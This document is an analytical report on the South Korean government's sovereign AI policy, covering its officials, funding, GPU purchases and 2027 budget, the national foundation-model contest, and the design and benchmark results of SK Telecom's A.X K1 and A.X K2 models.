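# The Lee Jae-myung government's sovereign AI policy and SK Telecom's place in it

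## What the government means by sovereign AI, and who has run the policy

Lee Jae-myung won South Korea's presidency in a snap election on 3 June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol. He pledged from the outset to make the country one of the world's top three powers in artificial intelligence, with models built in South Korea. His government has since created a presidential post for AI, set up an investment fund, bought processors and run an elimination contest among Korean developers. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, leads one of the three teams left in that contest, with models called A.X K1 and A.X K2. It also rents out computing power and runs a state-backed AI service for the public.

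The contest is about foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A.X K2 has 688 billion of them, a count that roughly indicates its size but not its quality. A developer who trains a model "from scratch" starts with random weights instead of somebody else's trained ones. Training runs on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia supplies most of those in the Korean project. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish their weights for download. Anyone with enough GPUs can then run and alter these open-weight models on their own machines.

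### Three senses of sovereignty

In its broadest use, sovereign AI means that a country can build, run and control its own AI models, data and computing without depending on foreign suppliers. Hardly any country could do all of that, and in practice the phrase can refer to origin (a Korean team trained the model), location (the computers are in Korea) or control (Koreans decide who sees the data, how people may use the system and whether it keeps running).

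A model can be sovereign in some of these senses and not in others. If a Korean company trains a model from scratch on Nvidia GPUs in a Korean data centre, the model is domestic by origin and location, and no foreign government can take it away because the company holds the weights. But the company will struggle to train the next model, or to serve many more users, if Nvidia stops delivering or the US government forbids the sale. If another firm runs a Chinese open-weight model in the same data centre, the model is foreign by origin, but the users' data stay in Korea, the firm can retrain the model as it likes, and the Chinese developer cannot switch off the firm's downloaded copy. The firm does not know everything that went into the training and has no claim on the next version, but it has most of the Korean developer's day-to-day control at a fraction of the cost. The case for training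 models in Korea therefore has to rest on the ability to make the next one.

Ha Jung-woo, the official most closely identified with the policy, has shifted his emphasis. When he entered government in 2025, 비즈한국's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* described the idea he had long promoted as AI that reflects a nation's own language, culture, institutions and values. One of its examples was foreign models that label the East Sea the "Sea of Japan". By September 2026, Ha was telling an audience at the National Assembly that a model's proficiency in Korean is only part of sovereign AI, which runs from electricity to use. He said Korea cannot do everything itself, and defined AI sovereignty as building the strengths it can and being able to fill the gaps with global partners on its own initiative, as 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI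 '전력'까지 넓혔다* reported.

The Korean model on Nvidia chips passes this test, provided Korea has an alternative. The definition is realistic but very loose. Almost any foreign purchase can count as filling a gap, and Ha offered no rule for telling a tolerable gap from a dangerous one.

"Korean control" may mean control by a company or a ministry rather than by the people whose data go into the system. 한겨레21's *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (2026) warned that talk of international competition and patriotism was obscuring data rights and democratic say over AI. A model could be Korean in all three senses without protecting those rights or giving the public that say.

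### What third place would mean

정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다 [정종오의 질문과답]* notes that the government made the top-three goal one of its formal national tasks, and complains that the Ministry of Science and ICT now behaves like a ministry of AI. In his address on taking a new post on 31 August 2026, Ha added the aim of making Korea an "irreplaceable" country in the global AI supply chain. 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*, reported the same two aims a week later. Ha's address, as 안 (2026) reports it in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*, set no index, threshold or deadline.

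Ha does measure Korea's progress by its models. In the National Assembly speech, he ranked Korea behind only the United States and China in core technology and foundation models, and credited the model contest and state support for GPUs and data centres. That ranking would mean Korea has already reached the goal, but it doesn't show how far Korea is behind the top two. Two days earlier, Ha had said the country must work out how to narrow its gap with the leading models. He gave no test score for any Korean model to support the ranking, and he is not a neutral judge of it.

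Measuring progress by investment, talent or use would give other answers. Investment is easy to count. When Ha took office, 비즈한국 reported plans for 100 trillion won of joint public and private money and for 50,000 GPUs. However, those figures measure effort, and a country can spend a great deal on mediocre models. Talent, meaning the researchers Korea trains and keeps, would be a better guide to its chances with later models. On use, an industry source cited in 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* said that the speed of adoption in industry and public services now matters more than the number of models and GPUs Korea has secured. That may be right, but it conflicts with sovereignty, since the quickest way to spread AI through an economy may be to buy it from abroad.

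### The argument for building at home

The government's case for sovereign AI starts with the danger of dependence. 심 (2026), in *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유[미토스 수출통제③]*, reported in June 2026 that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, argues that a country without its own AI will end up relying on someone else's. In an example of that risk, the United States placed an export control the same month on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, covered a press conference where Ha warned that such controls could come back at any time. He reasoned that the better models become at hacking, the more governments will treat them as strategic goods.

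Korea could instead use foreign open-weight models, which export controls cannot recall. In an interview with 최 and 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] 하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*, Ha conceded that anyone content with open models has no reason to build a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability. But he argued that unequal access to intelligence would become a gap in almost every industry. His argument holds only if a Korean model is better than the best one Korea could download for free, since a worse one would give the country very little protection.

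Columnist Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, advises looking for dependence in the supply chain before looking at the model (안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 소버린AI는?*). Ha largely shares this view. He told 최 and 안 that relying entirely on one company for GPUs would be a risk, and that Korea should diversify its suppliers and find ways to use accelerators from Korean chip firms. For now that is a plan, and the model contest still runs mostly on Nvidia hardware.

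The case for sovereign AI is weakest on whether Korea can build a competitive model. Nam reported growing doubts that the models in the contest can compete with the global leaders, but did not name anyone who holds them. Ha's claim of third place is one reply, but he also said the government should review whether the contest remains viable, and he acknowledged shortcomings in each of its first two evaluation rounds. A more modest defence is the approach 비즈한국 attributed to him in 2025, which was to catch up quickly with existing technology and turn it into services people want, without trying to invent everything at home. That is a reasonable industrial strategy, but it gives less protection against losing access to the best models, which is the danger Ha now stresses.

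The government also holds that the market will not do this alone. Ha argued on 8 September 2026 that no country outside the United States and China can compete in AI by leaving it to private companies. He wants the state to supply laws, institutions and budgets while companies do the work and invest in research. Asked whether Korean AI firms would ever manage without state support, he pointed to AI for All, the programme that offers every resident free AI services built on Korean models. He said that use would generate data to improve the models, and better services would draw more users, until people valued the services enough to pay and the state could "fade out" (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). The last step is doubtful, because users who are willing to pay for AI could pay a foreign company instead.

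A large carrier like SK Telecom might have trained its own models without public support, in which case the government would partly be paying for work the company would have done anyway. Ha's argument is about whether Korean firms can keep up with the frontier, so it doesn't establish how much any particular firm needed the help.

### Who decides

Three bodies share responsibility for the policy. The senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning advises Lee and coordinates the ministries. The secretary's office also has sections for scientific research, population and climate, and 정 worries that AI will crowd these out. The science ministry, under Bae, runs the programmes: the model contest, the GPUs, the National AI Computing Centre and most research funding. Bae previously headed LG AI Research. The Lee government raised his ministry to deputy-prime-minister level, and he has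 accompanied the president on several foreign trips to promote Korean AI.

The third body is the national AI strategy committee, formally the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Lee chairs it, and its members include ministers and outside experts. Accounts of its job differ. 장 assigned it long-term strategy. Ha, its standing vice chair, told 최 and 안 that it is an executing body, while the presidential office has a purely staff role. Jie (2026) reported in *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* that long-term planning would belong to the presidential office. 장's warning that the three bodies could review the same projects and add layers of decision-making looks well founded. The committee can influence the ministries in two ways. It has brought AI into the government's annual performance evaluation, and it gives an opinion on AI budgets,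 although the budget ministry still draws them up.

### Ha Jung-woo's departure and return

Ha studied computer science at Seoul National University and spent nine years as a research leader at Naver, the internet company, where he oversaw its Korean language model, HyperCLOVA X. On 15 June 2025 Lee made him the first senior presidential secretary for AI. Ha had already argued publicly that the state should secure AI chips and provide them to Korean firms, which would in return release their language models as open source. The Korea Times reported at the time that he also wanted Korea to lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence.

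In office he led the launch of the strategy committee and early policy design, according to 최 and 안 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*. He considers the committee's main achievement to be its national action plan, which assigns tasks to each ministry and tracks them. It is hard to establish how much else was his own doing, since the science ministry carried out the largest projects.

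Ha held the post for ten months. On 26 April 2026 the leader of the ruling Democratic Party urged him to run for parliament, calling him the architect of the top-three policy and telling him to complete it through legislation. President Lee accepted his resignation on 28 April (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee Accepts Resignations of Jung Woo Ha and Eunsoo Jeon*, 2026). Yi's *Korea's top AI official set for parliament run* (2026) quotes the political commentator Lee Kang-yun, who found the criticism that followed "partially understandable" because the post called for a longer commitment. A cloud industry official told Digital Today that the decision was "extremely bewildering" with the main projects unfinished. Ha's defenders argued, as the party leader had, that he could complete the policy through legislation. The Korea Times' *Regretful departure of AI aide* (2026) granted this argument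 some merit but replied that the ruling party already had a strong position in parliament, so one more seat was worth less than continuity in the presidential office.

Ha lost the Busan seat on 3 June to Han Dong-hoon, a former conservative party leader running as an independent. Han won by 1,382 votes, with 42.96 percent to Ha's 41.26, according to The Korea Times (2026).

The committee's previous standing vice chair, Lim Mun-yeong, had left on 6 May to run in another by-election, so both of the top AI posts outside the ministry were vacant. In June 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, reported that an Amazon Web Services executive would succeed Ha, but the appointment did not follow. 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, reported that the secretary's post had been vacant for 100 days by 6 August. Bae ran the committee in the meantime as co-vice chair. Ha later credited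 Bae with keeping the committee's work going, but said its chief disappointment was that urgent tasks had not moved fast enough during the gap. This rather supports those who had criticised Ha's departure.

On 30 August Lee chose Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party and a former Google employee, as the new AI secretary. He also brought Ha back as standing vice chair of the strategy committee, a minister-level post. Korean newspapers that have called Ha "vice chairman" since then are referring to his role on this committee.

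Ha came from Naver Cloud and Bae from LG AI Research, companies with a direct interest in their decisions because both were among the first five teams in the model contest. 비즈한국 reported a concern that GPUs might pile up at a few firms. Before taking office, Ha replied that state ownership of the chips would allow fair distribution and transparent use. Ownership alone does not guarantee that, and his reply did not address how rival models would be judged. His return drew a separate complaint that the same people were circulating through the top posts. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, defended the choice, saying Ha had recognised expertise and knew the committee's work because he had helped to launch it.

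## How the state pays: the growth fund, the GPUs and the frontier AI budget

On 26 November 2026 a committee of the National Growth Fund, the government's main vehicle for financing strategic industries, approved 2.2 trillion won (about 1.7 billion dollars) for a Hyundai Motor Group company that will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai and Kia. The state-backed part of the fund supplies only a little over half of the money. *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026) breaks the sum down into 1.76 trillion won of loans, including 763 billion from private lenders, and 441 billion won of share capital, including 225 billion from Hyundai's own affiliates. A headline figure for state support can therefore include loans and a company's own money.

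Public support for Korean AI takes four forms.

| Form of support | Who decides | Who bears a loss | Is the money new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and investments from the National Growth Fund | Two fund committees, with a secretariat at the state-owned Korea Development Bank | Lenders and investors; in riskier projects public money takes the first loss | Partly. Half should come from private sources, which might have invested some of it anyway |
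| Budget spending | The government proposes, the National Assembly votes | Taxpayers | Yes, where the yearly sum rises |
| GPU time in kind | The science ministry | Taxpayers, who paid for the chips or the rent | No. The budget has already counted it |
| State equity in the frontier AI programme | The science ministry, subject to a review by the Korea Development Bank | The state and private shareholders, on terms still open | Yes, from 2027, but it is already part of the ministry's budget |

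### The National Growth Fund

The fund grew out of the pledge of 100 trillion won for AI. By September 2025 the government had raised the figure to 150 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't expands national growth fund to $120 bil. to boost AI* (2025). But AI had to share the money with semiconductors, batteries, biotechnology, defence and other industries, so the larger fund does not necessarily offer more for AI. Some English-language reports call the fund the Public Growth Fund.

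The National Growth Fund, launched on 11 December 2025, is to provide 150 trillion won over five years, half from state-guaranteed bonds and half from the private sector (Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025)). Of this, 50 trillion is for low-interest loans, 50 trillion for infrastructure, 35 trillion for investment through other funds and 15 trillion for buying company shares directly. These official figures match the press reports. In July 2026 the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, announced that the fund would grow to 200 trillion won and that direct share purchases would rise from 3 trillion to 5 trillion a year (Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Accelerate Structural Reforms in Finance to Facilitate National Goal* (2026)).

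Very little of the growth fund is tax money at the outset. Its yearly scale rises from 30 trillion to 40 trillion won in 2027, with about 1 trillion from the budget, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 연 40조로 확대…미래산업에 돈줄 튼다* (2026). The budget money takes a subordinated position, so it absorbs losses before other investors lose anything, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025). For example, if the budget supplies 100 billion won of a 500 billion won investment and the investment loses 100 billion, taxpayers lose their entire share and the other investors lose nothing. Taxpayers would also have to repay the fund's bonds if the fund could not.

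The subsidy in these loans is much smaller than the amount lent. The commission planned interest of around 2 percent for large facilities and research projects. If a firm could otherwise borrow 1 trillion won at, say, 4 percent, borrowing at 2 percent saves it 20 billion won a year, and that saving is the subsidy. The subsidy is larger for a start-up that no bank would lend to, but the fund also takes on more risk.

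An investment committee and then a fund management committee choose the projects, while an advisory committee of outside experts discusses strategy. In April 2026, when the regulator named sovereign AI as one of the fund's "megaprojects", it criticised how projects reach these committees. It said the Korea Development Bank and the big financial groups found most of the deals and tended to look at a company's finances more than its technology (Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026)). It promised to involve venture capital firms in finding deals. 이데일리's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reported that by the end of November there were still calls to settle the fund's investment principles before it grew any further.

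The fund approved 2 trillion won of AI investments between January and April 2026 (Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters and holds talks* (2026)). The regulator put the fund's direct investment and other financing for AI-related firms at over 8 trillion won by the end of November, with more than 10 trillion to follow in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The 8 trillion is somewhat over a quarter of the 28.3 trillion won the fund had approved in all by then. If it includes the Hyundai project, which serves the carmaker's self-driving and robotics work, that one deal makes up more than a quarter of the AI total.

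Approval also comes well before payment. The Korea Development Bank expects to pay out 13.5 trillion won in 2027 on projects approved in 2026 and 2027, and may need to issue up to 18 trillion won of bonds that year (류 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*). Total approvals passed 32 trillion won at the start of December, when 17 investment funds under the programme finished raising 7.2 trillion won (박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*). Those funds are only now starting to look for companies to invest in.

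The fund's deal most closely tied to the model contest is with Upstage, a start-up that leads one of the two teams still competing with SK Telecom's. The state-backed fund is providing 100 billion won of the 560 billion won investment, the Korea Development Bank 30 billion, and private investors the other 430 billion (Digital Today). Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage* attributed the full amount to the fund. One of the private investors is SK Networks, which belongs to the same business group as SK Telecom. The public share is under a quarter, though it may have persuaded some of the private investors to invest. The fund also decided in May to put 800 billion won into FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips (Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*). Of all the fund's AI deals,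 this one bears most directly on the dependence on Nvidia.

### GPUs announced, bought and running

On 1 May 2025, a month before Lee's election, the National Assembly passed a supplementary budget that included about 1.46 trillion won for some 10,000 GPUs, the first of the promised 50,000. The Lee government carried out the purchase.

The largest GPU figure in circulation comes from Nvidia, which announced on 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, that it would supply Korea with more than 260,000. The government was to get up to 50,000. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group were each to get about 50,000 and Naver about 60,000, so roughly four-fifths were for companies. The announcement concerned future supply and did not commit the state to paying for the companies' chips. The 20,000 Hyundai GPUs in the growth fund's total may well be part of Hyundai's 50,000, in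 which case both totals count the same machines.

For 2026 the science ministry budgeted 2.08 trillion won for GPUs and planned to secure another 15,000. For 2027 it has 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs. These figures come from 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*. Together with the supplementary budget, these plans fund about 35,000 chips. The budget per chip is about 139 million won in 2026 and 385 million in 2027. The comparison is rough because a budget line can cover more than the processors and a newer chip does far more work. As chips improve, a target number of GPUs becomes a less useful measure of how much computing the country has.

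The National AI Computing Centre could account for the remaining 15,000. Digital Today's *national ai computing centre to get public growth fund investment* gives that as the centre's planned number of AI chips, and part of the money comes from the growth fund. Counting these chips towards the 50,000 risks double-counting, because they may be the same 15,000 as in the 2026 budget. They are also some way off, since the ministry and its private partners broke ground only in the summer of 2026.

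The number available for a big training job is smaller still. 장 reported in September that the government intended to start its frontier model before the Vera Rubin chips arrive, using 7,000 GPUs it already had and 8,000 rented from private companies. The state may have more than 7,000 running, because it also lends GPUs to researchers and the teams in the model contest. But its plan to rent more chips than it can supply itself suggests that it is still short of computing power. Renting also weakens Ha's old argument that state ownership would guarantee fair access, since a rented chip goes back to its owner when the lease ends.

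### The 2027 budget

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions (박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The vote covered all 825 trillion won of government spending, so it is little evidence of members' views on the AI plans. The Assembly approved the 9.4 trillion won that the science ministry had proposed in September for its AI budget (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). This is about 85 percent more than in 2026. In the September proposal, the science ministry had 57 percent of the government's total AI budget, and other ministries had the rest.

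| Science ministry's AI budget, trillion won | 2026 | 2027 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level models and technology | 2.61 | 5.59 |
| – of which GPUs | 2.08 | 3.85 |
| – of which data for frontier AI | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| AI services and use, including AI for All | 1.21 | 1.86 |
| Education, training and international cooperation | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Data-centre technology, AI for robots and machines, AI chips | 0.30 | 0.80 |
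| Total | 5.09 | 9.42 |

GPUs and data make up nearly three-fifths of the increase. The data money is meant to produce about a trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models are trained on. The ministry is adding much less for Korean chips and data-centre technology, although its budget for them has more than doubled.

장 recalled that critics of the 2026 budget had objected to so much money going to foreign GPU makers and to the few Korean companies able to run large projects. The 2027 budget is more open to that objection, because GPUs alone take 41 percent of it and most of that money will presumably go to Nvidia. Korea would then be paying more to a supplier that Ha says it should not rely on entirely. The counterargument is that nobody can train a frontier model without the chips, and Korean companies cannot afford enough of them on their own. The second point is true of a start-up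 like Upstage but less obvious for the largest business groups, several of which had arranged to buy tens of thousands of GPUs from Nvidia.

### One model instead of several

Half of the ministry's AI budget is for a single new project, the frontier AI programme. The September proposal allocates 3.85 trillion won to the Vera Rubin GPUs, 0.8 trillion to data and 0.025 trillion to recruiting and training talent, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, which adds up to 4.675 trillion. Officials round this up to 4.7 trillion or "about 5 trillion", while 김 gave 4.6 trillion for the budget as passed. The lower figure appears to be the same total with the last digits dropped, not a cut, because it was already in use at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, two months before the vote.

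After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June on whether the existing contest could keep up. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, explaining the change of plan, said they agreed that it could not, and that competition now required investment on a different scale (이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*). He also said that handing out 1,000 GPUs at a time to rival teams would not get Korea to the frontier (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). The contest will continue as a separate project.

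He is probably right on the technical point, because a team cannot use chips that its competitors hold, and the largest training runs need a great many at once. The consensus he reported is weaker evidence, because companies that hope to receive a very large investment have a strong incentive to recommend one. Concentration also has drawbacks. If the state backs only one team, it cannot compare results or fall back on another team after a failure, and it becomes the main backer of a company it cannot easily drop. Smaller firms worry about being squeezed out. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, told 김 that the government ought to correct any gaps caused by lopsided allocation. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted a fixed share of GPUs for small companies and university laboratories. His proposal would meet part of the objection without dividing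 up the frontier project.

The state plans to invest the money as equity, so it would own shares in whatever company or group of companies builds the model. Ryu wants private investors to put in a comparable amount, which would bring the total to nearly 10 trillion won, but he has not named any. Since the growth fund also lists sovereign AI among its projects, the rules will have to specify whether its money can count towards the private half. If it can, the state would partly be matching its own investment. A company that buys 10,000 GPUs with its new capital would normally own them, so it would be odd to count them towards the government's 50,000.

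Because this is an investment, the Korea Development Bank has to carry out a financial review, which Ryu expects to take considerable time. The review may be awkward, because a bank examining a share purchase will want to know how the state gets its money back. Ryu describes the model as a national security asset, which can be worth paying for even if it never makes a profit. By October the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company, which firm should lead it, or whether to let in foreign investors.

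Ryu considers parity with the richest American companies unrealistic and is aiming for a model close to the best Chinese ones, including the open models. 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, reports a more ambitious ministry plan to surpass the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The difference matters because a model slightly behind the free Chinese ones would leave Korea with little more than a team able to build the next one and some insurance in case Chinese developers stop publishing their weights. It is debatable whether that would be worth nearly 10 trillion won, and Ryu has said he is still consulting experts on what result would convince the public that the money was well spent.

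It is hard to trace how the government settled on the plan. At the hearing on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party demanded the records showing who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won, and where. Bae replied that he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the presidential office. He added that it was still at the ideas stage and that some minutes had not been written up (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Pressed again, he said that releasing the records would require consulting the other ministries and the presidential office. Park's complaint seems justified. The cabinet had approved the sum on 1 September, so the programme was well past the ideas stage, and the long vacancy in the presidential AI secretary's post had ended only two days earlier.

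Ryu said in October that the ministry would invite applications as soon as the budget passed, and might choose the recipient as early as February 2027. The last two teams in the contest may get some advantage, but companies that never entered it can also apply. 김 did not mention a call for applicants in a report on 3 December, the day after the vote.

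## The national model competition and SK Telecom's A.X K1 and A.X K2

In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, which Koreans shorten to "Dokpamo". The team leaders were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, an affiliate of the games company NCSoft. The ministry evaluates the teams' models roughly every six months and eliminates the losers. The remaining teams get GPUs, training data and help recruiting researchers. The goal is a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest global models, so the target rises whenever a developer abroad releases a better one.

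The ministry cut Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, gave one of the vacated places to the start-up Motif Technologies, and cut Motif in August. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, put the GPU support at about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, but didn't specify whether each team gets that many. The figures are almost certainly per team. SK Telecom alone trained A.X K2 on 512 B200s, far more than the 192 it would have received if four teams had split 768 equally. This isn't conclusive, because SK Telecom has its own GPUs, but Vice Minister Ryu has also described the contest as handing out 1,000 at a time to rival teams. If so, the total has hardly changed, from 3,072 GPUs for four teams to 3,000 for three.

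The choice of Motif later drew criticism in parliament. Five of the eight assessors who picked it had sat on earlier panels, and three of those had taken part in the round that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. This overlap gives a few people a lot of influence, although it is not evidence of bias and some continuity helps keep standards consistent.

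### What counts as an independent model

The ministry's minimum test of independence is whether a team started with random weights and trained them itself. A team may copy a published architecture, the plan of a model's layers and connections, because the plan contains none of the knowledge a model gains in training. It may also reuse inference code, the software that runs a finished model, because a programmer could rewrite that code without changing the weights. A developer who takes a foreign model's weights and trains them further on Korean text fails the test, however good the result. An image encoder, a smaller trained network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process, is a harder case. A team that borrows one with its weights has trained most, but not all, of its model from scratch.

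A public dispute over these distinctions began in January 2026. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Upstage presented its training records at a public session the next day, and Ko apologised. Critics then pointed out that Naver Cloud had used an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models, and that SK Telecom's inference code for A.X K1 resembled code from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Naver acknowledged the encoder and defended it as an engineering choice. SK Telecom answered that inference code has no bearing on whether a company trained its weights from scratch, which is correct under the ministry's test.

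On 15 January the ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to stay, but the ministry ruled that its borrowed encoder broke the independence requirement. The ruling follows from the test, but it was harsh because a company can replace an encoder far more easily than a language model.

The test also excluded a method that SK Telecom had recently used. The company built A.X 4.0, released in July 2025, by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 further on Korean text. In the same month it also released A.X 3.1, a smaller model trained from scratch, so the contest did not introduce it to that method. But because of the contest's rules, it would train its largest models from scratch too.

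The test does not cover borrowing through training data. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes using A.X 4.0 and other developers' open models to write part of the training text, so A.X K1 may have learned some things indirectly from Qwen. For A.X K2, the company used newer open models in the same way and took much of its English web text from a collection published by Nvidia. No foreign developer can take any of this back, so it does little harm to Korean control, but it makes "from scratch" a narrower claim than it sounds.

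### A.X K1

SK Telecom announced A.X K1 on 28 December 2025 as a "teacher model" that would pass its knowledge to smaller models (SK Telecom (2025)). Its partners were the games company Krafton, the software firm 42dot, the chip designer Rebellions, the search company Liner, the data company SelectStar, Seoul National University and the research university KAIST. Krafton helped develop the training method that lets users switch the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off.

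The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. It is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 192 subnetworks, called experts. A small router picks eight of them for each token, and one more is always active. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as in a 33-billion-parameter model, but the machine still has to hold all 519 billion parameters in memory.

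SK Telecom planned to train A.X K1 on 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The network between them was slower than expected, so after several days the company expanded to 1,536. Training took about 73 days and used about 10 trillion tokens. In SK Telecom's own tests on a mathematics contest for American school students, A.X K1 scored 89.8 percent, narrowly beating two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.4) and GLM-4.6 (86.0).

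The company also claimed a distinctive advantage in Korean, but its own figures offer little support for this. A.X K1 led by 0.3 points on one general Korean knowledge test, but it trailed both rivals on professional qualification exams and scored 48.8 on a test of Korean linguistics, where both rivals scored over 59. It was also well behind on long documents. SK Telecom attributed the general gap to its smaller computing budget, which is plausible but doesn't explain the model's weakness in Korean specifically.

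### A.X K2

A.X K2 followed on 29 July 2026 with 688 billion parameters. SK Telecom reached that size by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256, but the model still uses 33 billion parameters per token. It trained for about 70 days on about 8.5 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so A.X K2 needed about 15 percent less than A.X K1. The improvement must have come mainly from better data and methods. The company started with 16.2 trillion candidate tokens and used software to grade documents by educational value and difficulty, saving the harder material for the later stages of training.

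The main change in design is "sparse gated attention". Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and the computation it requires ordinarily rises with the square of the text's length. In A.X K2, a small "indexer" first ranks the earlier tokens, and the model then attends to only the top 2,048, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. A gate on the output reduces the attention wasted on uninformative tokens. SK Telecom's head of foundation models, Kim Tae-yoon, says the company developed the structure itself (안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨*). However, SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits the indexer to DeepSeek and the gate to other published research. The company's own contribution was to combine the two and find a more efficient way to train the indexer. In its tests, the change did not reduce quality on long texts.

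SK Telecom trained A.X K2 largely in FP8, a format that stores a number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. It had trained A.X K1 partly in FP8 too, but this time it also released the weights in that format. A.X K2 therefore needs about 646 gigabytes of memory to run, roughly half what it would need at 16 bits and less than the 1,038 gigabytes that the smaller A.X K1 needs at 16 bits. Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, change and sell them. The company keeps its Korean web data private, so others cannot reproduce the model.

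The table compares A.X K2 with the best of six open models that SK Telecom chose: Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. Artificial Analysis is an independent testing company.

| Test | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | Best of the six | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (school mathematics contest) | 91.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 (DeepSeek) | SK Telecom |
| Apex (12 very hard mathematics problems) | 1.0 | 45.8 | 28.1 (DeepSeek) | SK Telecom |
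| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional exams) | 68.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 (DeepSeek) | SK Telecom |
| KoBALT (Korean linguistics) | 51.0 | 73.0 | 75.3 (DeepSeek) | SK Telecom |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.9 | 84.0 | 89.4 (DeepSeek) | SK Telecom |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | – | 9.3 | 29.1 (GLM) | SK Telecom |
| Terminal Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | – | 36.0 | 65.9 (Kimi) | Artificial Analysis |
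| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 86.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 (GLM) | Artificial Analysis |

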